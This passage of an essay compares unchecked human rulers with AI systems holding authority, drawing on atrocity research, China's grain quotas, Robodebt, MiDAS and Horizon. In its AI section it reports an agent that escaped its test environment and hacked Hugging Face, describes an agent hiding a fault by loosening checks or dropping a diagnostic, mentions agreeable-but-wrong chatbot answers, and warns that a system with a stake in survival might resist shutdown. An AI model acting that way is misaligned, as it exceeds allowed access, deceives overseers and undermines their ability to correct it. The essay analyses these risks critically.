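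Later work supports the connection with war. *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* (Hoeffler, 2016) reviewed the statistical research and reported that about 93% of mass atrocities between 1900 and 2013 happened during wars within states. Armies and rebels kill civilians in these wars to drive away the other side's supporters, to frighten people into cooperating, or to pay fighters in loot.

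Concentration of power changes slowly in most countries, so it is unlikely to predict the year in which a massacre starts. A dictatorship may last forty years and commit one genocide. This could explain why war predicts the onset of killing better than concentration of power does, but not why upheaval also predicts severity better. Krain's evidence is therefore a real problem for the view that a regime's structure is the main cause.

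But most upheavals do not lead to genocide. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, Harff examined 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or politicide began during 35 of them, or 28%. According to Hoeffler, the factors that distinguished these cases included the type of regime, its ideology, whether its leaders came from an ethnic minority, and the severity of the upheaval. An earlier genocide more than tripled the risk. On this evidence, war makes mass killing much more likely, and the type of government helps to determine which wars lead to it.

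Weak checks may also contribute to the wars. Geddes and colleagues calculate that two thirds of civil wars and ethnic conflicts since the Second World War broke out under authoritarian rule. If unchecked rulers are more likely to provoke rebellions, a statistical comparison that holds war constant will understate the effect of weak checks. War and coups can also destroy checks, because governments suspend courts and ban opposition parties in emergencies. A possible example in Rummel's data is the Spanish Republic of 1936 to 1939, a marginally democratic government that killed a great many people during its civil war. A rating based on the constitution would miss such a breakdown, even if nobody could stop the killers at the time.

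Upheaval can also change who rules. Kim's (2016) study of revolutionary leaders and mass killing argues that revolutions bring to power a different type of leader from those who rise in other ways. If so, some of the killing after a revolution may come from the new leaders' aims, as well as from the collapse of whatever restrained the old ones.

### How the definition of killing changes the answer

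Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. In *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949-87*, Wayman and Tago (2010) compared Rummel's data on democide with data on genocide and politicide, and found that the choice of dataset can significantly change the results. According to the encyclopaedia article *Mass killing*, genocide and politicide require an intent to destroy a specific group, while democide also includes random killing and deaths from criminal neglect, with no minimum number of victims. The article reports that Wayman and Tago found that autocracy predicts mass killing in the broad sense but does not significantly predict genocide and politicide.

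Weak checks may explain mass killing in general better than they explain genocide. An unchecked government can starve prisoners, shoot suspects at random or work people to death for many different reasons, or out of indifference, but it will attempt genocide only if it also wants to destroy a group.

*Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat, 2006) used a third dataset, which goes back to 1820. It found that the probability of mass killing was lower only at very high levels of democracy and did not fall steadily as countries became more democratic. If that is right, a government with a few half-working checks may be about as dangerous as one with none.

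| Study | What it counts | Period | Main finding on power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rummel | Murder by governments, broadly defined | 1900–1987 | Killing rises steeply as control over society becomes total |
| Krain | Genocide and politicide | 1949–1982 | Upheaval predicts killing better than concentrated power |
| Harff | Genocide and politicide during state failure | 1955–1997 | Regime type matters alongside ideology and upheaval |
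| Easterly and colleagues | Mass killing | 1820–1998 | Lower risk only at very high levels of democracy |

Hoeffler avoids calling any of these factors causes, because few of the cross-country studies account for influences running both ways. For example, atrocities make countries poorer and more unstable, which may lead to further atrocities. This literature also has no source of chance variation like royal birth, which helped to isolate the effect of a monarch's ability. The correlation between weak checks and mass killing is well supported, especially for the broader definitions, but nobody has established how large the effect is.

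### China's fixed grain quotas

Rulers can also cause mass death without intending to. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 killed more people than any other famine in history, and Meng and colleagues trace a large part of it to a rule for collecting grain.

By the late 1950s China's government controlled the production and distribution of all food. It had banned private grain stores and stopped peasants from moving, so villagers lived on whatever their collective had left after the state took its share. Grain output per person fell by about 15% in 1959. Even so, Meng and colleagues estimate that rural people still had an average of 2,329 calories a day after the state took its grain, nearly three times the 804 they think the average person needed to stay alive. With that much food in the countryside, mass starvation was possible only if some places had far less than others.

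During the famine, provinces that produced more grain per person had higher death rates, a link that did not exist in normal years. Official harvest figures from the period are unreliable, so Meng and colleagues estimated output from weather, land and population, based on how these related to harvests in other years. They also found, using the 1990 census for 511 counties, that counties with good growing conditions had fewer surviving people born around the time of the famine, which fits the pattern across provinces.

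Grain quotas can explain the famine. The state took a larger share from productive regions and set each region's quota before the harvest, usually based on its output two or more years earlier. Verifying a harvest often took over a year, so officials could not easily change the quota when crops failed.

Meng and colleagues illustrate the effect with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of grain to subsist. There is a one in five chance that both regions lose 20% of their crop. Allowing for that risk, expected output is 240 tons in region A and 163 in region B. Planners want equal rations for everyone, which come to 134 tons for each of the three places, so they fix the quotas at 106 tons from A (240 − 134) and 29 tons from B (163 − 134).

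| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in a normal year | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Food left in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Food left in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

Region A still grows far more than region B in the bad year, yet only region A falls below subsistence. The general rule is:

food left = planned ration − (expected harvest − actual harvest)

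Each ton of shortfall in the harvest comes out of the farmers' own food. A 20% loss removes more tons from a larger harvest, so the more productive region loses more food. The bad harvest in this example still totals 336 tons, which would give each of the three places 112 tons if planners could adjust the quotas afterwards.

To estimate how many deaths the real quotas caused, Meng and colleagues compared their model's predicted mortality for the famine years with its prediction if every province's harvest had matched expectations. They attribute 32% to 43% of the famine's deaths to the quota system, depending on how they adjust for political radicalism and for differences between years. That is between 5 and 19 million people, given the full range of death toll estimates. They call the calculation back-of-the-envelope, and it does not rule out other causes. One earlier study they cite attributes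 about 16% of the deaths to political radicalism, which increased the amount of grain taken.

### Who could have stopped the quotas?

These estimates concern an inflexible rule rather than a lack of checks on the ruler. China had poor roads, few rural telephones and too few officials. Fixed quotas also served a purpose, because they gave local leaders less reason to lie. Those leaders under-reported harvests to keep grain and over-reported them to win promotion. A government with a strong parliament and equally bad information might have chosen fixed quotas too.

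However, the history that Meng and colleagues recount suggests that weak checks made the error larger and longer-lasting. A committee of about seven people made nearly all procurement decisions. Mao cut its meetings from twice a week to six times a year and took decisions away from local governments. A purge in 1957 had sent away many of the statisticians who might have projected the 1959 harvest. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, voiced concern about a possible famine, but other leaders did not believe him, and the government ignored his warning in that autumn's procurement. It began a systematic response only in the summer of 1960, after a large proportion of the deaths had occurred.

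The farmers had no way to refuse their quotas. Collectives delivered the grain even when this left them too little to eat, partly because they feared punishment and partly because they trusted the state to send food back. The 19 provinces in the study had about 400 million rural inhabitants, so one mistaken forecast could harm very many people. Automated rules in modern agencies can do the same on a smaller scale.

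After the famine, the government kept the fixed quotas but took less. Procurement fell from nearly 30% of output in 1960 to about 10% by 1965. Harvests per person sometimes dropped by 5% to 10% in later years, but no famine followed. This bears on the argument about authority because the state reduced the danger by limiting what it took, without first learning to predict harvests well. The comparison is imperfect because the later drops were smaller and the government had also abandoned its most extreme farming policies.

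The Soviet famine of 1932–33 may have worked in a similar way. Meng and colleagues note that it was also deadlier in more productive regions, and that even conservative estimates of the grain left in Ukraine imply an average of about 1,671 calories per person a day. They treat the similarity as a reason for further research rather than as proof that the two famines had the same cause.

### Did the killers need to be clever?

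These studies of killing and famine did not measure the rulers' intelligence. The best-known test scores come from the Nazi leaders whom the Allies tried at Nuremberg. Famous Trials, a website on court history, lists IQ scores from 106 to 143 for 21 defendants. The average is 128, higher than about 97% of the general population. High intelligence did not stop these men from taking part in atrocities.

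The scores give no support to the idea that the more intelligent defendants did more harm. Hjalmar Schacht, the former head of the central bank, had the highest score, and the tribunal acquitted him. The three acquitted men averaged 136, against 126 for the eleven sentenced to death. Ernst Kaltenbrunner, who ran the security police during much of the Holocaust, scored 113. Fritz Sauckel, whose programme deported five million people for slave labour, scored 118. With so few people, these differences mean very little.

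A comparison with senior officials elsewhere would be more informative. People who rise to run ministries, navies and central banks probably score well above average in most countries, whatever their governments do. *Anatomy of Malice*, by the psychiatrist Joel Dimsdale (2013), recounts that the two men who tested the defendants disagreed about whether their personalities were unusual. The psychiatrist Douglas Kelley thought one could find similar people in senior jobs anywhere, while the psychologist Gustave Gilbert considered them narcissistic psychopaths. Molly Harrower, an expert on the inkblot tests the two men had used, later wondered whether the defendants differed from upper-level executives. Hitler, Himmler and Goebbels died before the testing began, so the scores are not evidence about the ruler himself.

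Research on perpetrators' attitudes does not fill this gap. *Democidal Thinking* (Saucier and Akers, 2018) analysed texts from 20 cases of democide and identified 20 typical features of the mindset behind them, including essentialist beliefs, which treat a group's character as fixed. These findings concern what perpetrators believed and wanted, and people of any ability can hold such beliefs.

A sceptic could reply that great crimes need able organisers even if the person at the top is a fool. Sauckel's deportations depended on compulsory labour laws across occupied Europe, and Albert Speer's ministry estimated how many workers it needed and assigned them to factories. The evidence from Rwanda is more systematic. Hoeffler describes research showing that about 10% of the perpetrators caused 83% of the deaths, and that villages hard to reach after heavy rain suffered less violence. Much of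 the killing therefore depended on organised groups that could travel to their victims.

This objection is largely right about deliberate mass killing, where a dull dictator, like the idiot with the nuclear codes, depends on capable subordinates. But an atrocity may require only ordinary competence. Hoeffler also cites evidence that leaders in Bosnia and Rwanda had trouble getting regular soldiers to kill civilians and recruited thugs instead, some of them from prisons.

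China's famine required a different mixture of competence and incompetence. The state could collect grain from hundreds of millions of people, but it could not find out in time how much they had grown, and its leaders dismissed the warning they received. A much weaker state could not have enforced the grain quotas, but China's could have reduced them if it had been better informed and its leaders had been willing to listen. Such a system may be most dangerous when it is much better at carrying out decisions than at noticing that they are wrong.

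## How does an AI system with authority differ from a human ruler?

Rulers often seize power and fight to keep it, whereas an AI system normally gets its authority from an institution that can take it back. Present software has no army to defend its position, which is a large point in its favour. Whether a far more capable system could resist is a separate question.

### Taking authority back

Karl Popper asked whether people can dismiss their rulers without bloodshed. An agency that buys an AI system to handle benefit claims can switch it off peacefully, but the claimants can't, so to them the system is like an official whom somebody else appointed.

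Even the institution may need a long time to remove an AI system. The US defence department used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for research and intelligence analysis, partly through a data platform run by Palantir. Early in 2026 it asked Anthropic to lift some restrictions on military use. Anthropic refused, citing mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. The department planned to remove Claude by the end of August but missed the deadline because several systems relied on it (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, relaying a BBC report). Officials were still moving classified work off Claude in mid-September, despite fast-tracking the migration (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting that month (Federal Times, 2026, *US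 appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). By early October the department had stopped using Claude.

A powerful customer that badly wanted to leave took about eight months to stop using Claude, and it was replacing Claude with models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. Giving the work back to people would probably have taken longer.

The company that runs an AI model can withdraw it much faster than people can remove a human ruler. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. DeBardeleben (2026) recounts in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. An institution that depends on such a model may lose it at very short notice, even if it would need months to stop using it by choice.

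Withdrawing an AI system's authority is harder once the staff it replaced have gone. Suppose the welfare agency employed 200 caseworkers to review its 100,000 files each year, and kept 40 of them after it bought the program. If it withdraws the program's authority, those 40 can review 20,000 files a year and the other 80,000 must wait. The delay would hurt claimants too, so managers might reasonably keep a faulty program running while they hire. They also have worse reasons to keep it. The contract may commit them to several more years of payments, the people who approved the purchase would have to admit a mistake, and money already spent often influences the decision even though it shouldn't.

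The agency may also lose the ability to tell that anything is wrong. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that legislatures can safely delegate to bodies such as central banks because they can monitor and assess those bodies and revoke the delegation. Rost worries that a superintelligence would be too far above its overseers for them to assess it. Overseers can also become unable to assess a mediocre system if their own skills decline, as Dennett feared. If nobody at the agency still knows how to judge a disability claim, it cannot easily recognise a bad decision.

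### Losing the people who can refuse

A human ruler acts through other people, who can refuse an order, delay it or warn that it is a mistake. Regular soldiers in Bosnia and Rwanda were reluctant to kill civilians, and China's defence minister spoke up about a possible famine. These people created obstacles and gave leaders a chance to reconsider, though they did not prevent the disasters. When a program cancels benefits directly, there is no clerk signing 2,000 letters who might notice that many are going to people who are plainly ill.

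DeBardeleben describes an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI was testing an AI agent's hacking ability. The agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, which no person had directed one by one. The agent was still pursuing the task OpenAI had set, and OpenAI had deliberately made it less likely to refuse hacking work.

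AI models don't have to be perfectly obedient, because developers can train them to refuse harmful requests. But a developer can weaken that training in every copy at once, whereas a ruler who wants more obedient officials has to replace or frighten a lot of people. In the dispute over Claude, it was the supplier that refused, and the defence department turned to other suppliers. A company can refuse more firmly than a clerk who fears dismissal, but a government can get around one company more easily than thousands of reluctant officials.

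Removing subordinates also has advantages. Officials take bribes, pursue grudges and falsify reports, as local leaders in China did when reporting harvests. A program that applies a sensible rule correctly may treat people better than such officials. Removing officials does the most damage when the rule or the program's judgement is wrong, as is the case with mediocre AI.

### Bad news and agreeable answers

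Unchecked rulers may decide badly because their subordinates are afraid to tell them the truth. AI systems can mislead people without being afraid of them. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can favour agreeable answers over correct ones. An agent may also hide a problem because that is the quickest way to finish its task. In DeBardeleben's hypothetical example, an agent has to rescue a physics simulation that keeps failing. The agent could loosen the accuracy requirements or drop the diagnostic that revealed the fault. The simulation would then finish, and the scientists would have no warning that its results were wrong.

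*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 737 questions that required written answers. It scored each answer from 0 to 1 for directness, meaning how directly it addressed the question, and for correctness, meaning how well it matched an expert's answer. Every model averaged between 0.73 and 0.82 for directness, but none averaged above 0.45 for correctness. The models that scored higher for directness tended to score lower for correctness, although with 15 models this could be chance. A supervisor who does not know Colombian law would find it hard to tell good answers from bad ones.

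A dictator's officials mislead the person who makes the decisions, while an AI system with authority makes the decisions itself and misleads the person who should catch its mistakes. A ruler can encourage honesty by protecting people who bring bad news, but the supervisor of an AI system needs a source of information that the system does not control, such as a diagnostic it cannot switch off.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

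China's grain quotas affected hundreds of millions of people, but only within China. One AI model can serve hospitals, employers and government agencies in many countries and repeat the same error in all of them. Institutions could reduce this danger by choosing different models, if those models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes but have more of the remaining ones in common.

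Shared errors limit what an institution can gain by having several models vote. Manrique and colleagues tried this on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 75% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84% |
| Best single model | 91% |
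| At least one model correct | 98% |

The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting does not help. But if the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

In cancer care, it was much less common for at least one model to be right. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine leading models on 1,586 decisions taken from treatment guidelines, and no model was right on 35.7% of them. Many of these failures involved the initial choice of which guideline pathway applied to the patient. Some of the questions may be at fault, because an automated process generated them from the guidelines. Of the five legal questions that all 15 models missed, one referred to a document the models had not seen and another was ambiguous.

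Buying AI models from different companies does not guarantee that they will make different errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, ran 38 models through ten sets of questions, five times each. They also measured how similar the models' ordinary writing was, using a file-compression program, which saves more space when two texts share patterns. On a scale where 0 means no more shared error than chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the most similar writing averaged 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models may help, but it won't make their errors independent. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) measured agreement on 15 cases that had no single correct answer, and found that a panel of 16 models had about as much diversity as 1.69 independent voices. One model, run repeatedly,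 reached 1.43.

### Are the shared mistakes just hard questions?

Two models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data Kim and colleagues used and allowed for differences in question difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

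But Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own results, so questions that all the models get wrong for the same reason will look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed almost uncorrelated, and the correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. Their method can therefore hide shared errors where they are most common. Tieman and Markou allowed for wrong answers that every model is likely to choose, but not for some questions being harder than others, so their study doesn't settle the matter.

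If every model gets someone's case wrong, the reason makes little difference to that person, but it does affect the remedy. A human official could help if the models share a blind spot, but perhaps not if the case is hard for humans too.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) offers some evidence on how models' errors compare with people's. Spiro gave three older models 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, and measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any belief about the world. The difference in accuracy is more informative. The human crowd's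 average squared error was 0.084, while the best model's was 0.161. Evidently, many of the questions the models got wrong were possible to predict, though the crowd could follow the news while the questions were open.

Different models also make some of the same errors because they are forced to answer. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tested models on choosing the better-qualified job candidate. When leading models had to pick someone, they agreed on more than 75% of their errors, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When models could abstain, their agreement fell below the 33% expected by chance.

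### What one supplier did to job applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. Pymetrics recommended against 41.8% of applications, which a person was then unlikely to look at. The company kept each applicant's results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone at several employers.

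Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, a higher share than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation in which people applied more widely, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

Weak applicants would be rejected repeatedly under any system, so part of this pattern may be justified. Bommasani and colleagues point out that firms' decisions looked independent of one another in an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. But those researchers had designed the applications to be about equally attractive. Employers with identical tastes could still have seemed independent, because there were few differences in quality for them to agree about.

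In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the fear of exclusion is exaggerated because, if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who is unemployed but not how many people are. They take the loss of independent judgements more seriously, because several different assessments can identify good candidates better than one. Their argument about exclusion works for jobs but not for disability benefits, where a wrong refusal does not free up a place for somebody else, so a shared error can increase the number of people who go without.

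### Punishment and correction

An official who abuses their position can lose their career, reputation or liberty, and knowing this may restrain them. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls the lack of this restraint on AI systems "accountability asymmetry". Engineers can retrain or delete a system after it does harm, but it has no career to protect when it chooses an action, and the people and organisations around it bear the consequences.

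One response is to hold those organisations responsible, as the law already does for autopilots and medical devices. DeBardeleben mostly agrees, but points out that liability alone does not stop an agent from taking a harmful shortcut. Fear of liability has to lead the organisation to build controls that work before the action takes effect. Giving AI systems a stake in their own survival could let the threat of deletion deter them, but DeBardeleben warns that such a system might hide its faults or resist shutdown. Human rulers present a similar problem, since a dictator who expects prison after leaving office has a strong reason to stay.

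Nobody can readily punish an AI system, but this separates it from ordinary officials much more than from dictators, who are also hard to punish. This is a good reason to hesitate before replacing a supervised official with software, but it does not show that software would be worse than a dictator.

Punishment is also only one part of accountability. Rost follows a standard division of accountability into transparency, answerability (having to justify decisions to someone) and sanctions. Software cannot suffer sanctions, and it is doubtful that it can be answerable. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) observe in *The Digital Gorilla* that the legal rules on giving reasons and judicial review still assume a human official. A court may find that nobody in the agency can explain why the program refused a claim.

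Software can be far more transparent than an official, however. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, which produced complete results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each of them. Nobody could ask 495 hiring managers to assess the same people. They also found that the overall recommendation rates for each racial group met the usual US guideline, under which a group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. But at 10.6% of the positions they could analyse, Black applicants' rates fell significantly short. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find and remove when everyone uses one algorithm, because hiring outcomes then follow directly from its ranking instead of depending on how many algorithms' rankings interact.

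These advantages are substantial, but they depend on someone having access and using it. Language models are harder to test this way than the pymetrics algorithms because they can give different answers to the same question. Logs also help more with investigation than prevention. Hugging Face could reconstruct thousands of the agent's actions, but only after the break-in. Bommasani and colleagues needed pymetrics' cooperation to see its data, and they published their findings in 2026, more than three years after the last job application they studied.

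## What happened when institutions let simple software decide?

Institutions let software make binding decisions long before language models existed, and much of that software was very simple. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's pay over the year. Michigan's MiDAS accused unemployed people of fraud when two sets of records disagreed. The British Post Office's Horizon system kept branch accounts. MCAS, on the Boeing 737 MAX, tilted part of the aircraft's tail when a sensor reading was too high. These programs were less capable than even a dull dictator, so they are a better test than human rulers of whether something with very little ability can cause grave harm.

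### Robodebt's false debts

Australian law bases unemployment payments on what a person earned in each fortnight, but employers tell the tax office only what they paid someone over a longer period, often the whole financial year. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry into how the Department of Human Services used these totals. Between 2015 and 2019, the department compared them with the earnings people had declared. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, or agreed that the annual total was right, the department's system divided the total evenly among the fortnights and charged the person for any apparent overpayment.

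Suppose a single person with no children is unemployed for the first half of a year, then finds a job and stops claiming. According to YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September* (2017), the main unemployment payment was then A$538.80 a fortnight. The first $104 of fortnightly earnings did not affect the payment, but each dollar between $104 and $254 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above that by 60 cents. If the job pays $1,600 a fortnight, the person earns $20,800 over 13 fortnights, an average of $800 a fortnight over the full year.

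| Each fortnight of unemployment | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $800 |
| Reduction in payment | $0 | $402.60 |
| Correct payment | $538.80 | $136.20 |
| Payment received | $538.80 | $538.80 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $402.60 |

The reduction is 0.5 × (254 − 104) + 0.6 × (800 − 254), or $402.60. Over 13 fortnights this adds up to a debt of $5,233.80, which the scheme's 10% penalty raises to $5,757.18, although the person owes nothing. If the job had paid more than about $2,054 a fortnight, averaging would have reduced the entitlement to zero, and the department would have demanded back everything it had paid.

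Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but few people on unemployment benefits do. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford examined the data for the commission and found that only about 5% of people on this payment had a stable income over a year (*Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, The Conversation).

Before Robodebt, the department had compared records with the tax office for years. It picked out the 20,000 or so files a year that looked most likely to involve an overpayment, and an officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt removed the officer from most cases. The person now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Staff left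 the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

Many people never responded. Letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. When people didn't respond, the department averaged their income anyway. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. It could take the money from their current benefits or tax refunds, or send debt collectors.

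### Five years of warnings

The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme began, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A minute to ministers in February 2015 said that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was needed.

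In September 2016 the Department of Human Services expanded from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, reaching as many people in a week as its officers had once investigated in a year. By Christmas, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point, but ministers defended it.

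Several institutions could have stopped it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether averaging was legal, but left the question out of the April 2017 report and concluded that the debts were accurate based on the available information. Ministers then cited that report against their critics. The tribunal that hears welfare appeals did much better, though only for people who appealed to it. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, gave the first of five rulings explaining why the debts were unlawful. According to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the tribunal ruled against the use of averaging in at least 424 cases.

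When people won their appeals, the Department of Human Services corrected their debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. Each successful appeal changed only one case, which made the right of appeal a weak check. Carney's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (AUSPUBLAW, 2018) pointed out that the government could have appealed to a higher tier of the tribunal, whose decisions are public, but never did. The lower tier's decisions were not public, so most people with the same kind of debt had no way to learn that others had won.

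In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, and nobody asked for a final version. The scheme stopped in November 2019, after two people had challenged it in the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General had advised that averaged income could not prove a debt. That was five years after the first legal warning and nearly three years after the public outcry.

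The government had wrongly claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,100 each, and had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021). One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded a debt that she said he did not owe.

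The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and agreed to pay another $112 million. The commission later uncovered evidence that the court had not seen when it approved that settlement, and victims went back to court. In June 2026 a judge approved a further $548.5 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that $475 million of this will go to about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800. The payments are due before the end of 2026 (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*), about ten years after the first wave of letters. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, but SBS News puts the eventual cost at more than $2.4 billion.

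### MiDAS and automatic findings of fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. When an employer's records disagreed with a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no answer arrived within ten days, it recorded a finding of fraud.

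Some of the discrepancies came from averaging. MiDAS could spread the wages an employer reported for a quarter evenly over its 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 before losing their job halfway through the quarter would appear to have earned $500 every week, including while unemployed. The system went further than Robodebt by treating the discrepancy as deliberate dishonesty. Michigan could demand repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, so someone who had received $5,000 could owe $25,000 before interest. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported on innocent people who had been fined tens of thousands of dollars. The state auditor also found that the agency needed to give people a better explanation of why it was accusing them.

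MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed about 22,400 of these, which MiDAS had decided without any human involvement, and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then turned to about 28,000 others, in which staff had generally played some part. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year.

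Human involvement seems to have halved the error rate, though staff may have handled different kinds of cases from the ones MiDAS decided alone. Even with staff involved, the agency wrongly accused nearly half of its suspects, which is a terrible record. Having a person in the process clearly did not guarantee a careful decision. Experiments on human reviewers examine this problem more directly.

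Claimants sued in April 2015, and that autumn, about two years after MiDAS launched, the agency said that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. MiDAS therefore lost its authority faster than the other welfare scheme. It had wrongly flagged 40,000 people with valid claims, according to Bridge Michigan. In August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. Refunds could not undo all the harm, since some people had gone bankrupt or lost their homes while the state pursued them.

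### Horizon's missing money

In 1999, the British Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by a company that became part of Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most of those branches, used it to record sales and count cash. Horizon had no power to fine anyone or stop a payment, but if it showed more money than was in the till, the Post Office usually made the subpostmaster pay the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting.

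Software bugs could create such shortfalls. In 2015, a screen at the Dalmellington branch in Scotland appeared to freeze while a subpostmaster was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. Pressing the key again made Horizon record the delivery four times, so the branch seemed to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

Formally, people made every important decision. Post Office investigators chose whom to pursue, and juries and magistrates decided who was guilty. But many of them relied on Horizon's figures, much as a caseworker might approve a program's recommendations without reading them. From 2000, the courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Subpostmasters could rarely produce such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error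 records. Some subpostmasters pleaded guilty to a lesser charge to avoid prison.

The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at about 1,000. Many more people paid for shortfalls from their own savings without going to court. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report (2025) covers the effects on these people and compensation. According to Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025), the inquiry found that the scandal may have led to more than 13 suicides, and that senior people at the Post Office knew of bugs in the original version of Horizon while they "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

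Subpostmasters began complaining about unexplained shortfalls around 2000. The magazine Computer Weekly published several of their stories in 2009, and in 2013 a lawyer warned the Post Office that an expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell the courts about known bugs. The Post Office stopped prosecuting subpostmasters over these shortfalls in about 2015, but it went on defending its Horizon accounting software until a High Court judge ruled in 2019 that the original version had not been remotely reliable. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024. The Post Office kept using later versions of Horizon, but because it no longer treated the software's figures as proof of theft, people could no longer be imprisoned because of an error, even if some bugs remained.

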